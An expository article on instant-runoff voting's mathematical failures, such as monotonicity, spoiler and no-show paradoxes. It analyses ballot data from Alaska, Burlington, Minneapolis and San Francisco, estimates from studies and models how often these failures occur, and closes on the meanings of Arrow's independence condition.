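Reinforcement failures can arise even when IRV's choice looks beyond dispute. In one of McCune and Wilson's profiles, the IRV winner leads on first preferences and beats both rivals head to head, yet for each loser the electorate can be divided into two parts that the loser would win. Upward monotonicity cannot fail there, because IRV elects the Condorcet winner. Such examples are weaker because McCune and Wilson allow any division of the ballots. They consider a failure more serious when the split is between north and south, or between voters with and without degrees, than when the members of each group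 have nothing in common.

IRV's defenders can reply that many other methods also fail reinforcement. The mathematician H. Peyton Young showed that, given a few uncontroversial conditions, only positional scoring rules such as plurality and Borda satisfy it. Requiring reinforcement therefore rules out every Condorcet method as well as IRV.

### Whether it matters if nobody can exploit the failure

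*Monotonicity and IRV*, from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, calls the monotonicity failure "of little consequence". It treats monotonicity as much less important than later-no-harm, which IRV satisfies. Later-no-harm means that ranking an extra candidate below your existing choices never hurts those choices. A related defence is that nobody could use the failure on purpose, because voters would need to know nearly everyone else's ballots and act together in the right numbers.

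The 100-voter profile supports much of this. R's supporters prefer C to L, so they have a motive to put L first to get C elected, but between 9 and 15 of them would have to do it. If 17 did, their last choice, L, would win an outright majority. Five of them could instead elect C by ranking C first. L and C would then have 34 first preferences each and R 32, and C would win the final by 66 to 34. C would still win if more than five did this, so R's supporters would have no reason to exploit the monotonicity failure.

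Downward failures offer a better opportunity for strategic voting. Lepelley and colleagues prove that in a three-way IRV race, the voters who cause such a failure by changing their ballots always prefer the new winner to the old one. In their example with 100 voters, a has 32 first preferences, b has 38 and c has 30. Candidate c is eliminated and a beats b by 52 to 48. If three voters who rank b first, c second and a third move c to first place, a is eliminated instead and b beats c by 62 to 38. Those voters have elected their favourite by ranking it lower, but this works only if three to five of them switch.

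The paradox can also happen by accident, without such coordination. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, quote two researchers who find it hard to believe that voters would try to engineer it, and reply that endorsements, debates, scandals and advertisements move votes anyway. A candidate's last successful appeal to voters can therefore make them lose the election. Keskin et al. see this as a problem for democratic deliberation, because it becomes unclear whether a candidate should try to convince people at all.

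That answer is right about intention, but it doesn't show that the upward monotonicity failure harms the public. In the 100-voter example, C beats both rivals head to head before and after the nine voters switch. The switch makes L lose to C, whom a majority preferred to L all along. L can fairly complain about losing by gaining votes, but electing L before the switch was the more serious error.

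The rarity of public complaints is also weak evidence that the problem is rare. In 1995, Northern Ireland's chief electoral officer reported that 22 years of the single transferable vote, IRV's multi-winner relative, had produced no evidence of it. Miller answers that the problem is mostly invisible, because detecting it requires comparing the actual ballots with ballots that nobody cast. Researchers with full ballot records can make that comparison, and *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) lists Burlington's 2009 mayoral race and Alaska's August 2022 House election among the documented upward failures. But even full records don't show how opinion moved before polling day. If nine voters had switched from L to R in the final week of the 100-voter race, the ballots would look ordinary, and nobody would know that L had won because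 of the switch.

A recount could reveal the failure. Miller imagines a variant of the Burlington race in which a first count gives the Progressive 45 percent of first preferences, the Republican 28 and the Democrat 27, and the Progressive wins. Officials then discover that they credited the Republican with 2 percent of the vote that belonged to the Progressive. The corrected figures are 47, 26 and 27, so the Republican is eliminated instead of the Democrat, and the Progressive loses because of the extra votes.

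## Elections in which the failures happened

On 16 August 2022, Alaska held its first statewide IRV election, to replace Don Young, its late member of the US House of Representatives. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) checked 182 American races in which nobody had a first-round majority. The Alaska election had more of IRV's known failures than any of the others.

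### Alaska, August 2022

The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reconstructs the preference profile from the individual ballot records that the state published. *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) tabulates the ballots independently and reports the same numbers.

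| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first preferences and was eliminated. Half of his supporters had ranked Palin second, 29 percent had ranked Peltola second, and the rest had ranked only him. Peltola beat Palin in the final round by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

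The second choices of the other 134,772 voters never came into the count, and they favoured Begich heavily:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 8,408 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 37,599 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 5,240 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. As Clelland points out, nobody could have learned this from the official round-by-round results, because they omit the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters.

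Many voters ranked only one candidate, which leaves some doubt about what the electorate wanted. The 21,272 people who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola, and they could have overturned Begich's 8,408-vote margin over Peltola if about 70 percent of them had preferred Peltola. But among Palin's supporters who named a second choice, 90 percent named Begich. Voters who rank only one candidate may differ from those who rank more, so this isn't proof, but Begich's win over Peltola looks fairly safe. His win over Palin is safer still, because the margin is larger than the number of voters who ranked only Peltola.

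Palin was also a spoiler, because without her in the race Begich would have beaten Peltola. Spoilers under plurality are often minor candidates, but Palin came second in first preferences and reached the final round instead of Begich.

Peltola could have lost by winning over Palin's supporters. Palin was 5,163 first preferences ahead of Begich. Suppose that 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second:

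| Count | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferences, actual | 75,799 | 58,973 | 53,810 |
| First preferences, after the switch | 81,799 | 52,973 | 53,810 |
| New final round | 85,451 | – | 87,859 |

Palin is then eliminated first, and Begich wins by 2,408 votes. Begich would also have won if any number of these voters from 5,164 to 8,407 had done the same.

Palin's other supporters could not all have done this. If 5,164 of those who ranked Begich second had moved Peltola to first place, Palin would still have been eliminated, but each switch would have taken a vote from Begich in the final and given one to Peltola, who would have won by 84,615 to 82,695.

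Voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third could also have changed the result by staying at home. If 6,000 of them had, Palin would have been eliminated with 52,973 first preferences, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 votes to 79,451. By voting, they helped elect Peltola, their last choice. Graham-Squire and McCune describe this as the first no-show paradox documented in an American IRV election.

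They would have done better still by ranking Begich first, a tactic that voting theorists call compromising. Only 2,582 of them needed to do so, because each such ballot takes one vote from Palin and gives one to Begich. Begich would also have won if all 34,049 had done it. Clelland observes that supporters of IRV often tell voters they can safely rank their favourite first and still have their second choice count later, but that was wrong for these voters.

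Graham-Squire and McCune, who studied the 182 races, suggest that the August election was the only one in which voters might have seen the need to compromise in advance, since Palin was a polarising figure with a national profile and Peltola was a moderate. Few voters seem to have compromised. The same three candidates met again in November 2022, with a fourth who received less than 2 percent of the vote, and Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Compromising would not have helped this time, because Peltola had gained enough support, probably through higher turnout, to be the Condorcet winner. None of the August failures recurred.

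Clelland used the same records to model the August election under two other voting methods. Under approval voting, voters mark as many candidates as they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In Clelland's simplest model, Begich overtakes Peltola only if a little over a third of voters also approve their second choice. Clelland thinks a Peltola win is more likely, because voters in three-candidate races for alderman in St. Louis approved an average of only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates. Under STAR voting, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff in which each ballot counts for whichever of the two the voter scored higher. Begich would almost certainly have won under this method.

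### Burlington, 2009

The mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, which the 100-voter profile simplifies, followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The last three candidates were Kiss, a Progressive, Montroll, a Democrat, and Wright, a Republican. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots once the other candidates were out:

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
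|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Montroll was eliminated before the final round, in which Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Head to head, Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, so Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Wright was the spoiler, because Montroll would have won if Wright had not run. Wright was also the Condorcet loser but led on first preferences, so a plurality count would have elected him, a worse result than the one under instant-runoff voting.

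Kiss could have lost by gaining 750 first preferences. If 450 voters who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second had ranked Kiss first instead, Wright would have dropped to 2,547 votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

Wright led Montroll by 743 first preferences, so at least 744 voters had to leave Wright for him to fall behind. Montroll's head-to-head lead over Kiss was only 590, so if all 744 had ranked only Wright before switching to Kiss, Kiss would have beaten Montroll anyway. The example therefore includes 300 voters who already ranked Kiss second, because their switch doesn't change the head-to-head count between Kiss and Montroll.

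Burlington had no no-show paradox because Montroll's lead over Kiss was smaller than his deficit to Wright. To eliminate Wright, 744 of his supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss would have had to stay home. Montroll would have lost their votes in the final, and his lead over Kiss was only 590. In Alaska, Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes and trailed Palin by 5,163, so abstaining would have worked for Palin's supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola. Compromising, or ranking a second choice first, would have worked in both elections. In Burlington it needed only 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second.

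### Minneapolis, 2021

The election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council is the only one of the 182 races without a Condorcet winner.

| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |

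Gordon was eliminated, 79 votes behind Worlobah, who then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. In the other two head-to-head comparisons, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099 and Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, which completes a majority cycle.

Arab was a spoiler, since Gordon would have beaten Worlobah in a two-way race. This is a weaker objection to the result than in Alaska or Burlington, because every possible winner in a three-way cycle beats one rival and loses to the other. Removing the beaten rival would therefore always change the winner. If Gordon had won, Worlobah would have been the spoiler, and if Arab had won, Gordon would have been.

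Both kinds of monotonicity failure were possible in this election. Worlobah won with 2,879 first preferences. If 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had put Worlobah first, Worlobah would have had 3,335 first preferences. Arab would have fallen to 2,780 and been eliminated, and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.

Arab, on the other hand, could have won by losing support. If 80 of the voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped the two, Gordon would have had 2,880 first preferences, one more than Worlobah. Worlobah would have gone out, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,244 to 4,179. The result depends on how many of these 908 voters make the swap:

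| Voters who move Gordon above Arab | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 78 | Worlobah |
| 80 to 112 | Arab |
| 113 to 908 | Gordon |

If 79 voters make this change, Gordon and Worlobah tie for last place. These voters preferred both Arab and Gordon to Worlobah, so any number above 79 would have given them a better result. In the smaller range, however, the winner is the candidate they moved down.

The evidence for the cycle is thin. Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, while 2,886 voters ranked only one of the three. Minneapolis voters can rank only three candidates, so those who used two rankings on candidates eliminated earlier could rank only one finalist. A few more rankings of the finalists might have given the race a Condorcet winner.

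### San Francisco, 2020

The race for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2020 shows the downward failure on its own. These were the ballots when three candidates were left:

| First choice | Engardio second | Melgar second | Nguyen second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engardio | – | 5,237 | 3,316 | 5,566 | 14,119 |
| Melgar | 4,050 | – | 5,708 | 1,894 | 11,652 |
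| Nguyen | 2,251 | 6,909 | – | 1,695 | 10,855 |

After Nguyen was eliminated, Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. Melgar also beat Nguyen head to head, by 16,889 to 14,171, so IRV elected the Condorcet winner. There was no spoiler, and Melgar could not have lost by gaining support.

Engardio could have won by losing some first preferences to Nguyen. Suppose 800 voters who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had put Nguyen first instead. Nguyen would have had 11,655 first preferences, three more than Melgar. Melgar would have been eliminated, and Engardio would then have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363.

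The example is delicate, as that six-vote margin shows. With fewer than 798 switches, Nguyen at best ties Melgar, and with 803, Engardio and Nguyen tie in the final. Engardio wins outright only with 798 to 802 switches, so neither a campaign's plan nor an accidental shift of opinion was likely to produce that result. Alaska's upward failure had a range of more than 3,000 votes. Unlike the failures in Alaska and Burlington, this one would also have replaced the Condorcet winner with another candidate, so it does not show a mistake in San Francisco's actual result.

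### Repeal in Burlington, survival in Alaska

Burlington repealed IRV after the 2009 election. Graham-Squire and McCune mention the repeal as a reason not to dismiss rare failures, since a single failure can have large consequences.

In Alaska, Palin immediately called the system "crazy", "convoluted" and "confusing", and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called it a scam. But Graham-Squire and McCune show that Begich was the Republican with the strongest claim to the seat, and that Palin would have lost to either rival head-to-head.

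The first attempt at repeal, in November 2024, failed by 743 votes. *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, 2024) gives the final figures as 160,973 votes against repeal and 160,230 in favour. The state Republican Party had requested the recount, which widened the certified margin from 737 votes, according to *Recount affirms survival of Alaska's open primaries and ranked-choice voting system* (The Alaska Current, 2024). Begich won the House seat from Peltola at the same election, with 51.31 percent in the final preliminary count from the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office.

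The margin was much wider in November 2026, when the second repeal measure was losing by 18,655 votes in the state's unofficial count of 13 November. Percival reports complaints about confusing ballots, little-known candidates and attempts to manipulate the field, but none about Begich's loss in 2022.

Repeal might not have helped Begich. The 2026 measure would have restored party primaries and general elections in which each voter picks one candidate. Peltola wins a plurality count of the August 2022 first preferences with 40 percent. A Republican primary would have removed the split between Begich and Palin, but Palin had more first preferences, and as the nominee she would have lost to Peltola by the same 91,266 to 86,026. Begich might have won the nomination, since primary voters are a different group from general-election voters, but party primaries do not guarantee that a candidate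 like him reaches the general election.

The 2026 Senate race raised the question of spoilers again, because a second man named Dan Sullivan ran against Peltola and the sitting Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. The Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) describes state and federal inquiries into a newspaper report that Peltola's campaign had recruited spoiler candidates. Peltola denied recruiting them. Gooding's *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (2026) gives the certified result as 144,486 votes for Peltola, or 50.1 percent, to 131,965 for the senator. None of the losing candidates was a spoiler on those ballots, because Peltola had a majority of first preferences and would have kept it if any of her opponents had been removed.

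## How often the failures happen

In ballot data from 331 American political races, McCune and Wilson found only two single-seat races in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, Alaska's in August 2022 and Burlington's in 2009. The failure rate depends on which elections a study includes. IRV can fail this way only when nobody has a first-round majority, because a candidate with more than half of first preferences wins immediately and beats every rival head to head. Graham-Squire and McCune therefore counted only races without such a majority. Their 182 elections took place from 2004 to 2022, and most were for mayor or city council.

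| Failure | Races | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner loses | 2 of 181 | 1.1% |
| A spoiler changes the winner | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Upward monotonicity failure | 3 of 182 | 1.6% |
| Downward monotonicity failure | 2 of 182 | 1.1% |
| No-show or truncation paradox | 1 of 182 | 0.5% |
| Some voters could gain by compromising | 7 of 182 | 3.8% |
| The final-round winner lacks a majority of all ballots | 95 of 182 | 52% |

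The Condorcet figure leaves out the one race with a majority cycle. In a truncation paradox, voters would do better by ranking fewer candidates or, in the extreme case, by not voting. Apart from winners' failures to get a majority of ballots, every failure in the table comes from eight races.

The Condorcet winners in Alaska and Burlington actually lost. The monotonicity figures count races where some change to the ballots would have produced a failure, whether or not any voter considered making it. The compromise figure also relies on a loose test. It includes a 2008 county race in Pierce County, Washington, where the tactic would have worked if between 14,792 and 26,481 of one candidate's supporters had used it, but not if more had. Only three of the seven races pass a stricter test, in which the tactic still works if everyone with a reason to use it does so.

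With so few cases, a single race can change the rates. The sample has no Oakland races after 2020, so it omits the city's 2022 District 4 school board race, which allowed both kinds of monotonicity failure. Adding that race raises the upward rate to 2.2 percent and the downward rate to 1.6 percent. If the 181 races were a random draw from all such elections, two Condorcet failures would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 4 percent.

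Some of these rates are also minimums, because a program can check for a Condorcet winner with certainty but may miss the other failures. Minneapolis had 35 candidates for mayor in 2013, which makes billions of possible groups of losers to remove in a search for spoilers. In crowded races, Graham-Squire and McCune removed losers singly and in pairs, then repeated the search among the last ten candidates. An exact test for monotonicity exists only for three-way races with complete ballots, so their program alters batches of ballots in ways that might change the order of elimination, then recounts. It can miss a failure that a different set of changes would reveal.

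### Larger collections of ballots

Newer studies cover more elections, including those with a first-round majority. Fox and Bruyns collected 421 American races from 2004 to 2023 and found a majority winner in 228 and a Condorcet winner in 419. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 28 of them contests within the American Psychological Association. The two elections without one were the 2021 Minneapolis council race and the 2022 Oakland school board race. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two well-known cases, or 0.4 percent of the 536.

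Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in all 328 Australian elections they studied and in 98.69 percent of the 1,070 Scottish ones. But a Condorcet winner can still lose under IRV. McCune and Wilson, using a similar set of 325 Australian elections, report that IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner in the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, New South Wales.

Condorcet winners were much less common in internet polls. Of 22,309 polls on a free ranking website, 73.62 percent had one, and those averaged 33 ballots and nine options. With so few voters, ties are common, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. Public elections have thousands of voters and usually only a few serious candidates.

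Most of the American ballots in these collections come from the same FairVote archive, so the studies largely cover the same elections. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than the size of the collections suggests.

### Exhausted ballots

The only common failure in the 182 races was that the winner ended up with less than half of all ballots cast, because some ballots were exhausted.

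Voters may stop ranking by choice, or the rules may stop them, as Minneapolis's limit of three rankings does. Graham-Squire and McCune separated the 72 races in which such a limit prevented a complete ranking from the 110 in which voters could rank everyone:

| Races | Winner short of a majority of all ballots | Average share of those winners | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit prevents a complete ranking | 57 of 72 (79%) | 43.9% | 24.3% |
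| Voters can rank everyone | 38 of 110 (35%) | 47.7% | 42.2% |

The winner of a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had the lowest share. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ranking limits, because they matter only in crowded races, where more ballots would run out even without them. Removing the limits would not solve the whole problem. Alaska's 2022 races had at most four candidates and let voters rank all of them, but the winner still fell short of a majority in six of 13. The lowest winning share in those races was 47.2 percent.

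A winner with 45 percent of all ballots may still be the right winner. If many voters care about only one or two candidates, there may be no candidate whom a majority of all voters would support in a final, whatever the counting method. But the figures do weaken the common claim that IRV produces majority winners, and Graham-Squire and McCune advise its advocates to be more careful about promising them.

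### Scottish council elections

The largest search for monotonicity failures covers Scottish local elections. Most of these elect three or four councillors at once by the single transferable vote. McCune and Graham-Squire examined 1,079 of them, with a median of 4,790 voters each, and found some kind of failure in 62:

- 23 allowed an upward failure (2.1 percent).
- 17 allowed a downward failure, all in multi-winner elections (1.6 percent of those).
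- 39 allowed a no-show paradox (3.6 percent).
- In nine, a losing candidate would have won a seat if the ward had elected fewer councillors, a failure that cannot arise with a single seat.

Of the 23 elections with an upward monotonicity failure, 19 also had a no-show paradox. Eight of the downward monotonicity failures count as failures only under a looser definition, which McCune and Graham-Squire adopted to deal with ballots that rank only one candidate.

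These rates are a poor guide to how often IRV fails, because only 30 of the elections filled a single seat. One of those, a 2017 by-election in Perth, allowed both an upward failure and a no-show paradox. Elections with several seats can also fail in ways that IRV cannot, since a failure in IRV always requires a change in the order of elimination. In one Shetland ward in 2017, removing a single ballot would have delayed one candidate's election by a round and given another candidate's seat to a rival.

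### Rates in models of voters

Researchers also estimate these rates from models of how people vote. In impartial culture, each voter ranks the candidates at random. In impartial anonymous culture, every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. Spatial models assign positions to voters and candidates.

The classic question is how often IRV elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. With three candidates, IRV misses a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first preferences, so the rate under impartial anonymous culture follows from a short calculation. Let a, b and c be the candidates' shares of first preferences, with C last and nobody above one half. C beats A if C's supporters and the B supporters who rank C second add up to a majority. Every division of B's supporters between their two possible rankings is equally likely, so in a large electorate:

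chance that C beats A = (½ − a)/b

chance that C beats B = (½ − b)/a

Multiplying the two chances and averaging over all profiles gives 17/576, so IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner in 2.95 percent of elections. Since 15/16 of the profiles have a Condorcet winner, IRV elects the Condorcet winner in 523 of every 540 elections that have one, or 96.9 percent. The rate is about 96.3 percent under impartial culture and 99.6 percent in the American elections Todd and Volić studied.

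Estimates for other failures vary more. McCune and Graham-Squire list several estimates of how often upward monotonicity failures occur in three-way races. Lepelley and colleagues give 1.76 to 4.51 percent, depending on the model, with the higher figure for impartial anonymous culture. Quas gives 4.5 to 6.9 percent, while Plassmann and Tideman find less than 1 percent. The table compares the range of published estimates with the results for 361 actual single-seat elections that McCune and Wilson assembled from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. Both columns include elections with a first-round majority.

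| Failure | Models, three candidates | 361 real elections |
|---|---|---|
| Upward monotonicity failure | under 1% to 6.9% | 5 (1.4%) |
| Downward monotonicity failure | 2.0% to 3.8% | 3 (0.8%) |
| No-show paradox | 0.4% to 5.6% | 2 (0.6%) |
| Extra last-place ballots elect a loser | 7.3% to 15.8% | 12 (3.3%) |

The last failure, a violation of negative involvement, is the most common in both columns. This is partly because the test allows any number of new ballots, such as the 3,000 in the Minneapolis example, and because the failure can occur no matter how few first preferences the weakest candidate has.

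Plassmann and Tideman's spatial model estimates a no-show paradox rate of 0.38 to 0.47 percent, close to the real rate. Lepelley and Merlin's estimates, from the two models that treat all rankings alike, are about ten times higher.

### Close three-way races

An upward failure requires all three candidates to have more than a quarter of first preferences and the eliminated candidate to beat the winner head to head. Under impartial anonymous culture, the first condition holds in 17/128 of profiles, or about 13 percent, and the second holds in about 34 percent of those. The overall rate is therefore 4.5 percent, but the failure is impossible in most of the profiles in that average.

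Failure rates are much higher when lopsided races are excluded. For races in which all three candidates get more than 25 percent of the vote, McCune and Graham-Squire report estimates ranging from 10 percent, in Miller's work, to 51 percent, in a spatial model by Ornstein and Norman (2014) where the candidates are virtually tied. Miller also estimated the rate from English general elections, for which there were no ranked ballots. His estimate was 1.4 percent overall but 33 percent among extremely close races.

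Real elections give only a hint of the rate in close races. An earlier study by Graham-Squire and Zayatz covered California elections from 2008 to 2016 and the Burlington race. It found a single upward failure, Burlington's, and the rate depends on the comparison group:

| Elections counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All IRV elections | 1 of 135 | 0.74% |
| Those that went to a second round | 1 of 37 | 2.7% |
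| Competitive three-way races | 1 of 13 | 7.7% |

All of these rates are correct. The first is useful to a city that wants to know how often the problem will arise over many years of elections. The last matters more to a city that expects three strong parties, although one case in 13 is far too little evidence for a reliable figure.

### Why real rates are usually lower

Real races go to a second round about as often as races in the impartial anonymous culture model, but have fewer of the failures. In the model, 44 percent of three-way races have no first-round majority, and in Fox and Bruyns's American collection the share was 46 percent. Among the model's races without a majority, IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner in nearly 7 percent, and an upward monotonicity failure is possible in about 10 percent. Graham-Squire and McCune found rates of 1.1 and 1.6 percent in real races.

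Failures are probably rarer in real elections than in models mainly because the third candidate is usually weak. McCune and Wilson note in their work on the reinforcement paradox that real runners-up tend to be much stronger than the candidates who finish last. A candidate with 15 percent of first preferences can still be a Condorcet winner, but only with a great many second preferences. Voters' rankings are also less random than the models assume. Under impartial anonymous culture, 6.25 percent of three-way races have no Condorcet winner, compared with two of the 538 American elections, or about 0.4 percent.

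Few real races came close to a failure. In an earlier study of spoilers, McCune and Wilson drew 10,000 random samples of ballots from each of about 170 American races to see whether slightly different turnout would have mattered. Only five races produced a spoiler in any sample, so the low rate is probably not just luck, though the method can't account for a campaign with different candidates.

Incomplete ballots also affect the number of failures found. In American three-way races without a runaway favourite, the median share of voters who rank only one candidate is about 35 percent. When McCune and Wilson completed such ballots in the 361 elections by copying the second choices of voters with the same favourite, the number of races in which extra ballots ranking a losing candidate last could make that candidate win rose from 12 to 23. This method assumes that people who rank only one candidate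 have the same second choices as those who rank more, but some may have no second choice. McCune and Graham-Squire suggest that short ballots help explain why downward failures are rarer than upward ones, since a candidate can't move down a ballot that lists nobody else.

How a failure is defined can affect its measured frequency more than the choice of data does. In the reinforcement paradox, a candidate wins both parts of an electorate but loses the whole. McCune and Wilson found that some division of the ballots would produce the paradox in 103 of 416 real elections, or 24.8 percent, and in all 100,000 elections they simulated under impartial culture. When they allowed only divisions that kept each precinct together, the paradox was possible in nine of 304 elections, or 3 percent. Plassmann and Tideman generated pairs of separate elections, merged each pair and found that a candidate who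 had won both lost the merged election about 0.02 percent of the time.

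## Two meanings of independence of irrelevant alternatives

Begich would have won Alaska's August 2022 election if Palin had not run. Critics of such results often say that the voting method violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a principle they credit to Kenneth Arrow. But Arrow's condition is about voters changing their minds about a candidate who stays in the race, not about candidates leaving it.

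Arrow's independence requires that the collective order of X and Y depend only on how voters rank X against Y. The test compares two profiles with the same voters and candidates. Each voter ranks X and Y in the same order in both, but may rank the other candidates anywhere. The method fails if it puts X ahead of Y in one profile but not in the other.

A test of removal independence needs only one profile. The tester erases one losing candidate from every ballot, moves the candidates below up, and counts again. If the winner changes, the erased candidate was a spoiler.

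### Both tests on the 100-voter profile

L wins the original IRV count. Suppose that five of the 37 voters who rank R, C, L move C above R, or instead that R leaves the race.

| Ballots | L | C | R | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original first preferences | 34 | 29 | 37 | L |
| Five voters move C above R | 34 | 34 | 32 | C |
| R removed | 34 | 66 | – | C |

In all three rows, 66 voters prefer C to L and 34 prefer L to C. Candidates in an IRV count finish in the reverse order of their elimination, so the original order is L, R, C. After the five voters change their ballots, it is C, L, R. No voter has changed their preference between L and C, but the two have swapped places, which violates Arrow's independence. If only four voters had changed their ballots, C and R would have tied on 33.

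The last row shows a failure of removal independence, with R as the spoiler. C is not a spoiler, because L would beat R without C.

Plurality fails both tests too. R wins with 37 first preferences, but if four of C's supporters moved L above C, L would win with 38, even though no voter had changed their ranking of L relative to R. L would also win if C were removed, by 63 to 37.

The tests agree here because, under IRV and plurality, ranking a candidate last on every ballot produces the same winner as removing that candidate. The same is true of the Borda count, where a candidate ranked last on every ballot adds one point per voter to each rival's score. If removing Z changes the winner from X to Y under one of these methods, moving Z to the bottom of every ballot makes the same change without altering any voter's ranking of X relative to Y. Every spoiler effect under these methods therefore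 also violates Arrow's independence.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defines a spoiler without removing any candidate. Candidate A is a spoiler for B if B finishes ahead of C when every voter ranks A near the bottom, but falls behind C when some voters move A up.

Less ordinary methods can satisfy one condition but not the other. One such rule elects the first voter's favourite and orders everyone else by Borda score. Removing a loser never changes the winner, but the order of two losers can depend on where voters place a third candidate, which violates Arrow's independence. Another rule copies the first voter's ballot when there are three candidates and the second voter's when there are two. With three candidates, it satisfies Arrow's independence, but removing a loser can change the winner.

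### Arrow's dead candidate

Much of the confusion goes back to the example from which Arrow drew the independence condition. In it, a candidate dies after voters have filed their rankings. Arrow thought that officials should count the ballots after "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name", because otherwise the result would depend on "whether a candidate died before or after the date of polling".

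The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) objects that the story involves only one set of preferences, and only the list of available candidates changes. Arrow's condition is about two different sets of preferences over the same list.

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, argue that the story doesn't support removal independence either, because officials can erase a dead candidate and recount under any method. If R died after polling day in the 100-voter election, they would erase R's name and IRV would elect C, just as if R had died before the ballots were printed. Arrow asked only that the date of R's death make no difference, and it doesn't, even though the death itself changes the winner.

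Arrow's other example, about the Borda count, has a similar gap. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place, x beats z by 10 points to 8. Arrow pointed out that x and z would tie if y were deleted. They tie on 7 points each if officials erase y and rescore the shortened ballots. If officials keep the original scores and only declare y ineligible, x still wins by 10 to 8. Holliday and Pacuit note that Arrow's formal framework has a fixed list of candidates, so it does not cover rescoring shortened ballots.

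The example becomes a real violation of Arrow's independence if y stays on the ballot but the first two voters move it to last place, where the third voter already has it. Now x and z have 10 points each. Their collective order has changed, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

Arrow may have meant something stronger than the formal condition. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that his examples make sense if the order of X and Y must be the same in any two elections where each voter ranks that pair the same way, even if the elections have different candidates. That requirement combines the two kinds of independence.

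Paramesh Ray distinguished the conditions in a 1973 note in Econometrica. Blin wrote in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (1976) that Ray clarified how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology. One of these is condition alpha, from the theory of individual choice. Baigent cites Ray on the confusion between condition alpha and Arrow's condition. Condition alpha requires that someone who chooses an option from a long menu also choose it from any shorter menu that includes it. A diner violates it in a story credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser: he picks apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Removal independence applies condition alpha to the choices of an electorate instead of an individual.

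Blin agrees that Arrow's condition is not about the presence or absence of candidates, but still sees some relevance in the case of the dead candidate. If a candidate's presence can change the order of two others, voters have an opportunity to misreport their preferences tactically, and Blin sees preventing this as the strongest reason for requiring Arrow's independence. The two conditions are still confused in later work. Darlington (2017) defines independence of irrelevant alternatives in terms of a loser dropping out and the votes being recounted, and cites Arrow for this definition.

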